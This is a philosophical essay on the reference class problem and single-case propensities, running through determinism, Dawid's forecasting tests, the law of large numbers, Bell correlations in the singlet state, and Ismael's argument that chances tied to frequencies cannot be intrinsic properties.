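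Eagle makes a similar objection to propensity theorists who derive chances from the symmetries of a set-up. Treating heads-tails and tails-heads as a single outcome is one way of finding a symmetry, and we can't rule it out by reflection alone, because some quantum particles do behave that way statistically. This objection seems to me weaker than the one about the runner, whose three figures are all correct. Here, if one theory gives two heads a chance of 1/3 and another gives it 1/4, a few thousand double tosses would make it fairly clear which was wrong.

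People who regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief have to decide which cases to treat alike. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics examination. One could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects, or from other students' results in statistics. Someone who knew of no relevant differences between the students, or between the examinations, could reasonably rely on either estimate if it were the only one available, but the two will usually differ. A more permissive subjectivist could avoid the problem by allowing any degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anybody.

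Hájek separates an epistemological problem from a metaphysical one, which is whether any one value is the man's true chance, and if so which. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that "the chance that he dies" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Leeds" is. The man has one chance of dying given that he is forty and another given that he is a forty-year-old smoker, and there is no further question about which is really his. Broad gave much the same reply to von Mises in 1937.

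The epistemological problem remains, because the insurer has to set one premium. Hans Reichenbach, a frequentist, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here would be the smokers who run. But suppose the man does have a heart murmur, 5% of forty-year-old men with murmurs die within the year, and nobody has figures for smoking runners with murmurs. Neither of the classes with known rates includes the other. Their rates, 0.8% and 5%, don't determine the rate for men in both classes, which could be higher than either.

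I don't think Hájek's solution to the metaphysical problem excludes single-case chances. Leeds is at some distance from every town in England, and one of those distances is its distance from the town we are in. In the same way, the man's chance of dying could be his chance conditional on everything that is actually true of his situation, though the difficulty for the single-case theorist is to say what "everything" covers. Eagle thinks Hájek is roughly right, but doubts that we can always make do with conditional probabilities, since a person deciding what to do seems to need an unconditional one.

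### Everything relevant, or simply everything

Gillies discusses two single-case theories. In James Fetzer's, a propensity depends on the complete set of relevant conditions present at the time, meaning those that make a causal or lawful difference to the outcome. In the theory of David Miller and the later Popper, it depends on the complete physical situation. Given that both smoking and running make a difference, both theories imply that the runner's chance is neither 1% nor 2.5%, and that it is 0.8% only if nothing else makes a difference.

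It could easily be that no runner has a 0.8% chance of dying within the year. Suppose that 450 of the 500 are in good health and have a 0.2% chance, while 50 have undetected heart disease and a 6.2% chance. The expected number of deaths is 450 × 0.002 + 50 × 0.062 = 4, as before. On a single-case view, the published rate is an average of chances that differ from man to man.

Fetzer's theory is most attractive where the list of relevant conditions is short. In *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones*, Miller (2007) describes a half-silvered sheet of glass that transmits some photons and reflects the rest. Each photon has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through. Nobody knows of a practicable way to change the frequency of transmission by selecting photons in advance, although people are free to look for one. Broader classes still give other values, since most photons pass through an ordinary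 window, but no one has found a narrower class that does. This is a reason to call 0.5 the chance for each photon, and there is no such reason to call 0.8% the chance for each runner.

Miller's other example, the quincunx, is less clear. It is a sloping board studded with pins, down which balls bounce from a funnel into slots at the bottom. With the funnel in a given position, the balls form a stable distribution. A more delicate adjustment of the funnel might send every ball into the same slot, but uncontrollable movements of molecules prevent anyone from making it. Here the frequencies are stable because of limits on what we can control, and further facts about a ball may still be relevant to where it lands.

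Fetzer's theory, like Popper's test for leaving out conditions, seems to rely on chances to determine which conditions are relevant. This need not make the theory circular, because laws of nature might settle relevance whether or not anyone knows the chances. But a critic who doubts that the man's year has a single correct description is unlikely to accept that there is a complete list of what matters in it.

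The list of relevant conditions may also be very long. Miller considers the chance that a certain person will die on 15 March next year, which depends on the person's age, his health and the loyalty of his friends. In a chaotic system, very small differences can grow into large ones, so almost anything early and near enough to affect the event might be relevant. Miller therefore treats each propensity as dependent on the state of the universe at the time. Popper came to a similar view, and wrote in 1980 that propensities are ultimately properties of the whole physical world.

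Defining a propensity by reference to the whole universe sounds extravagant, and it seems to conflict with Popper's earlier remark that rain in Borneo doesn't affect a coin in London. Miller makes this more plausible by distinguishing what defines a quantity from what determines it in a given case. His example is his taxable income, which includes anything he earns abroad. Events at home alone therefore don't define his income, but they do determine it in years when he earns nothing abroad. Similarly, the whole universe may come into the definition of a propensity while the glass alone determines its value.

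If that is right, the theories will give the same chance whenever Fetzer's list is complete, because adding irrelevant facts doesn't change it. Miller's theory has the advantage that someone can say what a chance is without first drawing up the list, but the disadvantage that the conditions it mentions occur only once.

### Conditions that never recur

Popper proposed testing a propensity by repeating the trial, but nobody can repeat the state of the universe. Even two tosses of one coin in the same room happen at different times, and so in different total situations. Solis-Labastida and colleagues conclude that if single-case chances exist, we cannot find out what they are. They discuss experiments in which physicists compare frequencies for pairs of particles at several detector settings, and they see no clear connection between those frequencies and a separate propensity for each pair.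 This is awkward for Popper's interpretation, because he introduced propensities largely for quantum physics.

People were uneasy from the start about applying propensities to unrepeatable events. Miller quotes the discussion of Popper's paper at Bristol in 1957, in which the philosopher A. J. Ayer said he could see what had the propensity in the case of a die but not in a horse race. R. B. Braithwaite would not have applied propensities to horse races at all, and the physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier thought "probability" had a meaning only where there were relative frequencies. Popper answered ten years later that a person betting on a horse may want to know its propensity to do well in a race. Miller points to the word "a", because the bet is on this afternoon's race, while a propensity to do well in *a* race still belongs to a repeatable kind of event.

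Gillies objects that Miller and the later Popper turned a scientific theory into a metaphysical one. Miller grants that nobody can test an isolated statement about a single-case propensity, but he says the same of an isolated statement about a body's velocity at an instant. Physicists test such statements together, by supposing, for example, that the body moves uniformly for a while or that certain forces act on it. We can test statements about propensities together too, if we suppose that a propensity stays constant over many trials or changes in a regular way. Models of contagion, for instance, include rules for how the chance of infection changes as a disease spreads.

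The comparison with velocity is a good answer to anyone who wants a separate test for every chance. In an earlier paper, *Single-case probabilities* (1991), Miller sketched a rival to the propensity theory on which physical probabilities are instantaneous frequencies. But physicists can test velocities together because the laws of motion apply to all bodies, regardless of their colour or the day of the week. To test propensities together, we also have to assume that some differences between trials don't matter, and we can't tell from the propensity theory which ones.

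Eagle reports Colin Howson's objection to this step. If a doctor somehow learned that the runner's chance of dying was exactly 0.8%, she might want to apply that figure to another patient who also smokes and runs, but has a different job, diet and grandfather. To do so, she would have to set aside some details of the original case while holding the relevant ones fixed. But if the chance belongs to the original case in all its detail, everything is held fixed trivially, and there is no rule for setting anything aside. Each event then has its own reference class, which avoids the choice between classes but means that one event's chance can't be used to learn about any other event.

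Howson's objection is strongest against someone who treats each single-case chance as a brute fact, and weaker if chances depend on physical properties in a lawlike way. If a photon's chance of transmission depends only on the glass, the wavelength and the angle, then anything we learn about that chance for one photon applies to every other photon for which these are the same. The doctor could reason the same way if medicine had such laws. Since it doesn't, the doctor has to compare groups of patients, and a believer in single-case chances has no better way of choosing the groups than a frequentist.

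A defender can reply that a chance can exist without repetition, even though we need repetition to know it. This is logically correct. A tree had some definite number of leaves at noon a thousand years ago, though nobody can now count them. But the cases differ, because everyone already understands what it is for a tree to have a number of leaves, whereas the dispute about the runner is over whether there is anything to know.

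The photons are better evidence because they are repeatable enough for us to discover a stable frequency, and as far as anyone can tell, no further description of a photon changes that frequency. It is reasonable to think that each photon would have had the same chance of transmission if it had been the only one. It is a large extrapolation to conclude that every death and horse race also has a definite chance. Miller openly calls this a metaphysical conjecture, which we should judge by how much it explains. But the critic also extrapolates in concluding from cases like the runner's that *no* trial has a chance except relative to a description.

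### Determinism

If the world is deterministic, a complete description of its state at the beginning of the year, together with the laws of nature, implies which of the 10,000 men will die that year. Conditional on that state, 100 of them have a chance of dying of 1 and the other 9,900 have a chance of 0. The published 1% is then the average of these chances.

Miller accepts this consequence. If the physics of the quincunx is deterministic, then each time a ball hits a pin, its propensity to bounce off at any particular angle is either 0 or 1. Single-case propensities can take other values only in an indeterministic world. But where conditions produce stable frequencies that can't in practice be altered, as on the board, Miller is willing to define the probability of a single outcome by those frequencies. This is sensible, but the resulting probability isn't a single-case propensity.

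Eagle thinks that denying coins and roulette wheels any real probabilities, except perhaps 0 and 1, departs too far from the ordinary concept of probability. It is also hard to reconcile with classical statistical mechanics, which successfully explains the behaviour of gases by assigning probabilities between 0 and 1 to systems whose molecules move deterministically. Ronald Giere, another single-case theorist, treated such probabilities as useful fictions. Popper instead held that large-scale events are themselves indeterministic, which Eagle finds ad hoc.

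The single-case theorist seems right that if a man's death this year is already inevitable, his chance of dying isn't *really* 0.8%, however useful that figure may be to his insurer. But the theorist has no account of the probabilities that casinos and physicists use in deterministic settings. If these are objective, they must hold relative to a description that leaves something out, such as the exact speed of the wheel or the position of each molecule, so they depend on a kind. It doesn't follow that all chances other than 0 and 1 depend on a kind. That would follow only if the whole world were deterministic, and the half-silvered glass is some reason to think it isn't.

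### From groups to individuals, and back

Dawid, a statistician, calls a theory of probability "groupist" if it treats probability as primarily an attribute of groups, and "individualist" if it treats it as primarily an attribute of individuals. He then tries to derive one person's risk from each starting point.

Dawid begins with groups and asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. We might use the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex who smoke, drink and exercise as he does. Dawid calls this an "individualized" risk and thinks it very useful, but it isn't yet Sam's own risk. It would come closer if the rate settled at a stable value as we added more facts about Sam. Dawid calls that value a "deep" risk. There is little evidence that the rate does settle, and evidence would be hard to collect, since each added fact leaves fewer people who match Sam.

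Even an endless series of trials by one person might not reveal the chance of success on the first trial. Suppose Karl can retake his statistics examination as often as he likes, and each pass makes him more confident while each failure makes him less so. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. After each random draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of reds drawn approaches a limit, but the limit may be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the early draws. The chance of a pass at the first attempt is surely 1/2, whatever the limit. To find it by repetition, we would need many fresh urns, or many copies of Karl who had never taken the examination.

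Dawid starts from individual probabilities, such as those of a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening. We can compare these figures with the weather, though not with "true" probabilities. On the days when the forecaster says 30%, it should rain about 30% of the time. This test alone is too easy, because if wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% will pass it, but will fail if we look only at every other day. The strictest version of the test allows any selection of days that uses only the information the forecaster had, which is close to the idea behind von Mises's place selections.

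Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, the difference between their forecasts approaches 0. Frequencies in groups therefore tightly constrain probabilities for individuals, even if we don't define those probabilities as frequencies or assume that any two days are alike.

Which forecasts are correct still depends on the forecaster's information. A forecaster who also knows the wind speed will give different figures, and on days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better-informed forecaster's figures will vary but average 40%. This is how the runners' 0.8% could be a weighted average of 0.2% and 6.2%. Forecasts between 0 and 1 can also be correct in a deterministic world, if the forecaster doesn't know enough to predict perfectly. However, no method of forecasting from past weather can guarantee success in these tests whatever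 the weather does.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, draw a related distinction between estimating one individual's probability and making predictions about many people at once. They argue that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for predictions about many people, but can't solve it for one individual.

Dawid's results don't quite establish his conclusion that objective individual risks do not exist. They show that a forecaster can do well, and that others can check the forecasts, without assuming that such risks exist. A single-case theorist could say that the complete state of the world is the richest possible body of information, and that chances are the forecasts correct relative to it. But Dawid's tests concern the long run, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of days, or men, and still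 pass every test. Even someone who knew the complete state of the world before every trial, and the outcome of every trial in an endless series, could not use these tests to determine the chance that this one man dies.

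## How the chance of one trial bears on many

Even if a single coin toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, whatever other tosses do, it doesn't follow that a long series of tosses will probably be about half heads. That depends on the chances of combinations of results. Popper needed to connect the chance of one toss with frequencies in a long series, because he proposed to test propensities by comparing them with frequencies. Critics can argue that the chances of combinations are facts about many trials, which a propensity in a single trial can't determine.

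### What the law of large numbers assumes

The usual link between single chances and frequencies is the weak law of large numbers. Suppose that trials are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. Then the chance that the share of successes differs from p by more than a given margin, however small, approaches zero as the number of trials grows. If Sₙ is the number of successes in n trials, then for every ε > 0,

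P(|Sₙ/n − p| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞

The proof shows where independence comes in. The variance of a quantity is its expected squared distance from its mean, and for one trial this is p(1 − p). The variance of Sₙ is the sum of the variances of the separate trials plus, for every ordered pair of different trials, a covariance:

P(both succeed) − p²

If the trials are independent, every covariance is zero, and the variance of the share Sₙ/n is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the share differs from p by ε or more is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²). For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.05, this bound is 1%.

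The chance of success on each trial doesn't determine the chance that two trials both succeed, so the law of large numbers also needs an assumption about the joint distribution. It doesn't require full independence. Suppose a coin is fair on the first toss, and each later toss repeats the previous result with chance 0.9. The share of heads still approaches 1/2, but more slowly than if the tosses were independent. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for independent tosses.

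Eagle has a different worry, about the strong law of large numbers, by which the frequency converges to p with probability 1. If probabilities are propensities, the law seems to describe a disposition concerning a disposition. And since the law is a theorem, the disposition that makes it true would have to be mathematical, which is hard to understand. Eagle doesn't think using the weak law instead would help.

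The objection seems answerable. The theorem is conditional. If the trials are independent and each has chance p, then the series has certain chances. Whether any real series meets the condition is a physical question. Similarly, we can use geometry to combine two forces at right angles without there being any mathematical forces. But this answer assumes that the whole series has chances of its own, and a propensity theorist has to explain where they come from.

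### Two machines

Machine A tosses a fair coin 100 times, independently. Machine B tosses a fair coin once and copies the result 99 times. Before either machine starts, each of its 100 results has a 1/2 chance of being heads.

On machine A, all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences are equally likely, so the chance of getting from 40 to 60 heads is the sum of C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰ for k from 40 to 60, or about 0.965. On machine B, that chance is 0, because the machine produces either 100 heads or none.

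Dawid's urn falls between the two. It starts with one red ball and one green ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Before the drawing starts, every draw has a 1/2 chance of being red. But in 100 draws every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of 40 to 60 reds is 21/101.

| | Each result, in advance | Both of the first two | 40 to 60 out of 100 |
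|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A (heads) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.965 |
| Dawid's urn (reds) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.208 |
| Machine B (heads) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first column is the same for all three machines, so it can't determine the other two columns. Machine B is a particular problem for anyone who thinks that a chance of 1/2 just is something that makes a frequency near 1/2 likely. They could reply that one run of machine B is a single trial, and that in many independent runs about half will be all heads. That is true, but calling the runs independent is again making a claim about several trials together.

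### Chances that change along the way

A believer in single-case propensities has a better reply, which is that the advance chances are not the only chances these results have. Chances change as events unfold, as they did for Lewis's visitor in the labyrinth. Once machine B's first toss has landed heads, the chance that its second result will be heads is 1. The chain rule of probability combines such chances:

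P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

For 100 heads on machine B, this gives 1/2 × 1 × 1 × … × 1, or 1/2. On machine A every factor is 1/2, so the product is 1/2¹⁰⁰. For two reds from the urn it is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, because after a red draw the urn holds two red balls and one green. If we know the chance each result would have after every possible sequence of earlier results, we can work out the joint distribution.

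This answers the case of machine B well. When the machine produces its 37th result, its memory and copying device are physically present, and the memory already holds either "heads" or "tails". The advance chance of 1/2 was an average over those two possibilities. None of this depends on a class of similar runs, since it would hold even if someone built the machine, ran it once and scrapped it.

The reply needs chances that never come about. If the first toss lands heads, it must still be true that, had it landed tails, the second would have been certain to land tails. Someone who counted only the chances that actually arise couldn't recover the joint distribution. This shouldn't trouble a propensity theorist, because dispositions, like the fragility of the glass in its padded box, are largely a matter of what would happen in other circumstances.

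Eagle finds a difficulty with conditional chances. On the standard definition, P(A | B) is the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). A propensity theorist seems to mean instead the chance that A has in the physical situation that B creates. Heads has a chance of 1/2 once somebody tosses a fair coin, but it is unclear whether there is a definite chance that somebody will toss it, and without that chance the ratio is undefined. This hardly affects the machines, since each earlier result has a chance. The theorist can also define the chance of a sequence as the product of the chances of its results, each taken in the situation that the earlier results create. The ratios then agree with those chances by definition.

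The chain rule needs only the chances of later results given earlier ones. Given that machine B's second result is heads, the probability that its first was heads is also 1, but the second result has no tendency to produce the first. In *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism*, Sen and Del Santo (2026) treat this kind of direction as essential to propensities. They observe that a very hot day may give someone a propensity to drink cold water, but drinking cold water has no propensity to bring about a hot day.

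### Causal isolation

The chain rule doesn't explain why, on machine A, the chance of heads stays at 1/2 whatever the earlier results were. According to Eagle, the single-case theorist Ronald Giere can explain this independence by causal isolation. If one toss doesn't change the coin, the tossing arm or the table in any way that matters, the next toss has the chance it would have had anyway. All the conditional chances in the chain rule then equal the unconditional ones, so we can multiply the unconditional chances.

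This improves on von Mises's view that only a long series of observations could establish independence. We can now expect independence because of the way a machine works, and if we don't find it, we can look for the cause in those workings. For example, the coin might pick up a little grease whenever it lands heads, which could affect later tosses.

The proposal should be that the chances of isolated results multiply once we have taken everything in their common past into account, because two results can be isolated from each other and still be correlated. Suppose a computer tosses a coin electronically and sends the result to printers in Leeds and Lisbon. Neither printer affects the other. Before the toss, each has a 1/2 chance of printing "heads", but they must print the same result, so multiplying their chances gives the wrong answer. Their agreement comes from the toss, which is in their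 common past. After the toss, each printer's chance of printing "heads" is either 0 or 1, and multiplying the two chances gives the right answer.

"Isolated" also has to mean more than "making no difference to each other's chances", or the proposal is empty. Relativity supplies a strict physical test. On the usual understanding, two events cannot influence each other if light could not travel from one to the other. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cross 30 kilometres, so measurements in two laboratories that far apart pass the test if they take place within, say, a hundred-thousandth of a second of each other.

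### The singlet state

Measuring the spin of an electron along any chosen axis gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Physicists can prepare two such particles together in what they call the singlet state,

(|up, down⟩ − |down, up⟩)/√2

and send one to Alice's laboratory and the other to Bob's. Whatever axis Alice chooses, her particle has a chance of 1/2 of giving "up", and so does Bob's. But if they choose the same axis, they never both get "up". Independence would make the chance of this 1/4. More generally, when the angle between their axes is θ,

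P(both up) = ½ sin²(θ/2)

The chance of "up" on both sides is 0 when the axes are the same, 1/4 when they are at right angles and 1/2 when they are opposite. The chance of "up" on either side alone is 1/2 in every case.

Like the two printers, the particles might leave the source with opposite instructions, so that if one would give "up" along a certain axis, the other would give "down". Supposing that the common past leaves them with chances instead leads back to such instructions if the chances multiply. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's chances of "up" along the same axis, given everything in the common past. If the chance of each joint result is the product of the separate chances, then ab = 0, because they never both get "up", and (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0, because they never both get "down". So one of the chances is 1 and the other is 0, which amounts to a pair of instructions.

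John Bell showed in the 1960s that no such instructions can reproduce the quantum predictions. A simple version of the argument uses three axes in a plane, 120° apart. Alice's particle carries "up" or "down" for each axis, and Bob's carries the opposite. With three axes and only two possible instructions, at least two of the axes must have the same instruction. If Alice and Bob pick two different axes at random, there is therefore a chance of at least 1/3 that Alice's particle has the same instruction for both, and then their results will be opposite. Quantum mechanics gives opposite results a chance of cos² 60°, or 1/4. Experiments of this general kind have agreed with quantum mechanics. (The argument assumes that the choice of axes has nothing to do with the instructions.)

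The two measurements can pass relativity's test for isolation, yet their results still depend on each other, even given their whole common past. Either isolation doesn't guarantee independence, or the particles aren't isolated despite the distance between them. Philosophers disagree about what this means for causal explanation. Bas van Fraassen used the correlations in 1982 to argue against realism about causes. Suárez (2004), in *Causal processes and propensities in quantum mechanics*, treats the same argument as a guide to the causal models that remain available.

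The list of instructions gives the results on all three axes a joint distribution, though nobody can measure one particle along more than one axis at once. Solis-Labastida and colleagues point out that a version of Bell's inequality follows from the existence of such a distribution and the ordinary axioms of probability, without assuming locality. A frequentist has grounds for rejecting the distribution. Von Mises imagined a tennis player with an 80% chance of winning a tournament in London and a 70% chance of winning one in New York that begins the same day. The player can't win both, but it would be absurd to add the figures and get a 150% chance of winning one or the other, because they refer to different collectives.

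Solis-Labastida and colleagues think that long-run propensities, unlike frequencies, allow probabilities for measurements that nobody makes, so for propensity theorists the experiments may point to a failure of the probability axioms. That seems more drastic than necessary, because a propensity theorist can say what each arrangement would tend to produce without accepting a joint distribution over arrangements that cannot be combined.

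### A propensity of the pair

Popper's own view easily accounts for these probabilities. If the propensity belongs to the whole arrangement, including the source, both particles and both detectors, then for measurements along the same axis the arrangement has a propensity of 1/2 for "up, down", 1/2 for "down, up" and 0 for the other two combinations. It would have these propensities even if no other such pair ever existed. So although the singlet shows that the chance of each result doesn't always determine the joint chances of several results, it doesn't show that the chances for one pair depend on what happens to other pairs.

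However, the pair's propensity is not made up of propensities of the two particles. Suppose there are two singlet pairs, and Alice measures a particle from the first while Bob measures one from the second, along the same axis. The chance that both get "up" is 1/4. If Bob had instead measured the partner of Alice's particle, the chance would have been 0. Any measurement on Bob's particle alone would have had the same chances in either case, so the difference comes from how his particle is related to hers.

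In *Quantum holism*, Ismael and Schaffer (2016) call nature nonseparable if we can't always fully specify the state of one thing without referring to things in other places. Recent accounts of quantum tendencies start from this idea. *The Physics of Unresolved Uncertainty* (2026) treats an entangled state as a single joint potentiality that can't be decomposed into two independent parts. In *The Propensity Approach to Quantum Systems*, Weinert (2025) bases propensities on a system's structure, which includes both its components and the relations between them.

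On accounts like these, a propensity can still be a property of an individual system, but that system may be a pair of particles 30 kilometres apart. We can therefore no longer use spatial separation to tell where one system ends and another begins. There is also no obvious reason to limit the system to two particles. If they interact with their surroundings, the system that has the joint propensity may grow, perhaps until it includes everything. Miller and the later Popper reached roughly this conclusion for other reasons.

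The physicist Nicolas Gisin (2026), in *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond*, suggests that nature can create only a limited amount of new information in a given volume and time. Describing 20 highly entangled particles takes about 2²⁰ numbers, or a little over a million, whereas describing two separate groups of ten takes only 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048. If nature couldn't produce the information for the larger system quickly enough, the 20 particles might split into the two groups. Gisin calls the idea very sketchy and admits that it isn't even a model yet.

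### Neither result comes first

The chain rule seems to work for the singlet too. If Alice measures first, she has a 1/2 chance of getting "up". If she does, Bob's chance of getting "up" along the same axis falls to 0, so the chance that both get "up" is 1/2 × 0 = 0, which is correct. But when light can't pass between two events, relativity doesn't fix their order in time. For some moving observers, Bob measures first and Alice's chance is the one that falls. The product is the same, but the two versions differ in which result was a matter of chance and which was already settled. Neither laboratory has an equivalent of the copying device in machine B.

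An argument by Michael Esfeld and Gisin sharpens the difficulty. Suppose the first result can depend only on conditions at its own location and in the past, while the second can also depend on the first. Since each result is first for some observers, neither can depend on the other, and Bell's theorem then rules out the quantum correlations. Muciño, Okon and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Relativistic Quantum Collapse*, reply that the argument gives the results different roles when neither is really first. That seems right, but then the chain rule can't explain the correlation as it did for machine B, where one result changed the chance of the next. *Gisin's Argument and the Limits of Causal Explanations in Relativistic Spacetime* (2026) extends the argument to genuinely probabilistic results, and describes the question of what relativity forbids here as still largely open.

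Muciño and colleagues defend theories in which quantum states really collapse at random. They assign a state to every slice through spacetime in which light can't connect any two events. The moment just before Bob's measurement lies on many such slices, some passing before Alice's result and some after it. If she gets "up", his chance of "up" is 1/2 relative to the slices before her result and 0 relative to those after it. Muciño and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because the probabilities are conditional on different states. They require only that the states on different slices never make incompatible results certain. This is consistent, but each state belongs to a whole slice, so nothing in Bob's laboratory fixes his chance, and it isn't one definite tendency present there at that moment.

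Gisin keeps a definite tendency in each laboratory. On his account, the propensity of Bob's particle to give "up" stays at 1/2 until light from Alice's measurement could have reached it, a ten-thousandth of a second later. If Bob waits longer than that, the propensity changes abruptly, though no measurement on his side could detect the change. If he doesn't wait, both propensities are still 1/2 when the results occur, and multiplying them gives a joint propensity of 1/4, which is wrong. Gisin accepts that the joint propensity doesn't factorise, p(a, b) ≠ p(a) × p(b), and considers this the one real surprise. He suggests thinking of the two results as a single random event that appears in two places.

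This avoids action at a distance, but it gives up the claim that the chances of single results, taken as history unfolds, fix the joint distribution. Sen and Del Santo's model appears to need a similar addition. They represent propensities by weights on arrows from events to their possible effects, and an arrow can run only to effects that light from the event could reach. So no arrow could run from Alice's result to Bob's, and separate weights on the arrows leading to each result would not show that the results are always opposite.

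The philosopher Richard Healey reaches the more radical conclusion that chance is relative to a location in spacetime. *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* (Healey 2026) discusses pairs of photons that always give the same result when Alice and Bob set their polarisers alike. Suppose they do, and Bob's counter registers "yes". The chance that Alice's counter registers "yes" is 1 relative to a place and time that light from Bob's result could have reached, but 1/2 relative to her own laboratory just before the measurement. Both chances are objective, and neither is an intrinsic property of her result. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (Healey 2026) presents this as a natural revision of Lewis, who made chance relative to a time. Relativity has no absolute time, so a location in spacetime has to take its place, and the admissible evidence there is whatever could have reached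 that location.

For Healey, Bob's result doesn't alter the chance of Alice's. About half of all her results are "yes". If we sort them by Bob's results, one group is all "yes" and the other all "no", but sorting the records changes nothing in her laboratory. Healey need not explain this further because he denies that quantum probabilities are physical propensities or frequencies. He considers them objective because anyone who accepts quantum mechanics ought to match their beliefs to them. A propensity theorist can agree, as Gisin does, that chances are relative to a location, but needs something physical to explain the perfect match between the results, and nothing in either laboratory alone could explain it.

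## Whether a chance tied to frequencies can be an intrinsic property

For Popper or Gisin, the chances for one singlet pair would be the same whatever happened to the other pairs. Many frequency theorists have to deny this, because they hold that the results of other trials partly determine the chance. In her 1996 paper, Ismael argues that because of this dependence, chances tied to frequencies can't be intrinsic properties of the systems that have them.

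### A thousand trials

Suppose that in all of history physicists measure the spin of exactly 1,000 electrons in a certain state, once each. Of the first 500, 250 give "up". What is the chance that the next one will?

Actual (or finite) frequentists equate the chance with the overall frequency, so their answer depends on the 500 trials still to come. If 250 of those give "up", the total is 500 out of 1,000 and the chance is 1/2. If 260 do, the chance is 0.51. The final frequency could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and on their view it is the chance even before the remaining trials take place.

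Suppose the chance is in fact 1/2 and the trials are independent. The chance of getting exactly 250 more "ups" is then

C(500, 250)/2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.036

There is therefore a chance of about 0.964 that the future will be an undermining one, that is, incompatible with the chance being 1/2.

Rounding makes undermining much less likely but still possible. If the chance is the final frequency rounded to the nearest tenth, the present chance of 1/2 is undermined only if the remaining trials give fewer than about 200 "ups" or more than about 300. The chance of such a result is less than one in 100,000.

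*Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer 2024) studies undermining in worlds whose whole history is a few coin flips. With two flips, the possible histories are HH, HT, TH and TT. If the actual history is HT, a frequentist gives heads a chance of 1/2 on each flip, and so gives each history a chance of 1/4. There is then a chance of 1/2 that the history will be HH or TT, in which case the chance of heads would have been 1 or 0, respectively.

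If the actual history is HH, the chance of heads is 1 and the other histories have no chance of occurring. They are still possible in the broad, metaphysical sense. By Ismael's definition, a statement about the present chances is underminable if it is incompatible with some future that is possible in this sense, even if that future has no chance of occurring.

If the trials never end and the chance is a limiting frequency, the present chance depends entirely on the future, because the first 500 results have no effect on the limit. If the trials are also independent, futures whose limiting frequency differs from the present chance have a total chance of 0, but they are possible, since a fair coin could land heads forever.

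### The test for an intrinsic property

Ismael's test starts from the idea that a thing has its intrinsic properties whatever distinct things are like intrinsically. Let P be a property of a thing a. P is intrinsic to a if, for every distinct thing b and every intrinsic property S that b might have, there are possible worlds of all four kinds:

- a has P and b has S
- a has P and b lacks S
- a lacks P and b has S
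- a lacks P and b lacks S

Ismael applies this to Diana, Princess of Wales. Diana and England are distinct, so there are possible worlds in which Diana exists and England has no royalty. She isn't Princess of Wales in any of those worlds, so that property isn't intrinsic to her. Her mass passes the test, because it could have been the same whatever England was like.

Without the restriction to *intrinsic* properties of b, even being made of gold would fail the test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one thing can't be made of gold while another has the property of being such that nothing is made of gold.

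The argument about chance has two main premises, which Ismael shows to be incompatible:

1. The chances at a time are an intrinsic property of the world at that time.
2. The chances supervene on the whole history of the world, but not on any initial part of it.

By the second premise, two worlds with the same complete history have the same chances, but two worlds that have been alike so far may have different chances. It follows that the present chances rule out some possible futures. If they were compatible with every possible future, each possible continuation of our past would occur in some world with those chances. Since complete histories fix the chances, every world with our past would then have them. The chances would therefore supervene on the past, which contradicts the premise.

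But the world now and the world next year are distinct. If the present chances were intrinsic to the world now, they would be compatible with every intrinsic character the world might have next year. They are not, so the first premise is false. In the example, two worlds could match perfectly until the 501st trial, with the same electron in the same apparatus, and still differ in the chance of "up". The chances would differ because 250 of the later electrons give "up" in one world and 260 in the other.

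### Trials elsewhere

The same reasoning applies to other systems existing at the same time. Suppose the 1,000 trials take place simultaneously in 1,000 laboratories, and 500 electrons give "up". According to actual frequentism, each electron had a 1/2 chance of giving "up". If one electron in Lisbon had given "down" instead, an electron in Leeds would have had a chance of 0.499. Ismael calls such chances "radically unlocalized", even though physicists assign them to systems in particular places.

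This dependence differs from the kind found in the singlet state, because the electrons in Leeds and Lisbon need not have a common source and their results can be independent. The Lisbon result doesn't affect anything in Leeds, just as a birth in Lisbon changes the average size of a European family without thereby affecting a family in Leeds.

A frequentist can still respect the idea that the same set-up always has the same chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this idea, the stable trial principle, which says that exactly similar trials *in the same world* have the same chances. All 1,000 trials in the example satisfy the principle because they share one frequency. But an intrinsic property must also be the same in duplicates in different worlds, where the frequentist's chances can differ.

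In *Finite Frequentism in a Big World*, Tosh defends a form of actual frequentism in which trials belong to the same reference class only if their pasts are qualitatively identical. Oddly, this means that an event can have a chance other than 0 or 1 only if the universe contains perfect duplicates of its entire past, meaning everything from which light could have reached it. Even so, the chance of an event here would depend on what follows those duplicates elsewhere, so it would not be intrinsic to anything here.

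### Which chances a future can undermine

Ismael's argument applies to more than actual frequentism, which is easy to criticize. Reichenbach's hypothetical frequentism identifies a chance with the limiting frequency there would be if the actual sequence of trials went on forever. Van Fraassen's modal frequentism identifies it with the frequency there would be if someone repeated a suitably ideal experiment often enough. Whether a future can undermine these chances depends on what makes such statements about unperformed trials true.

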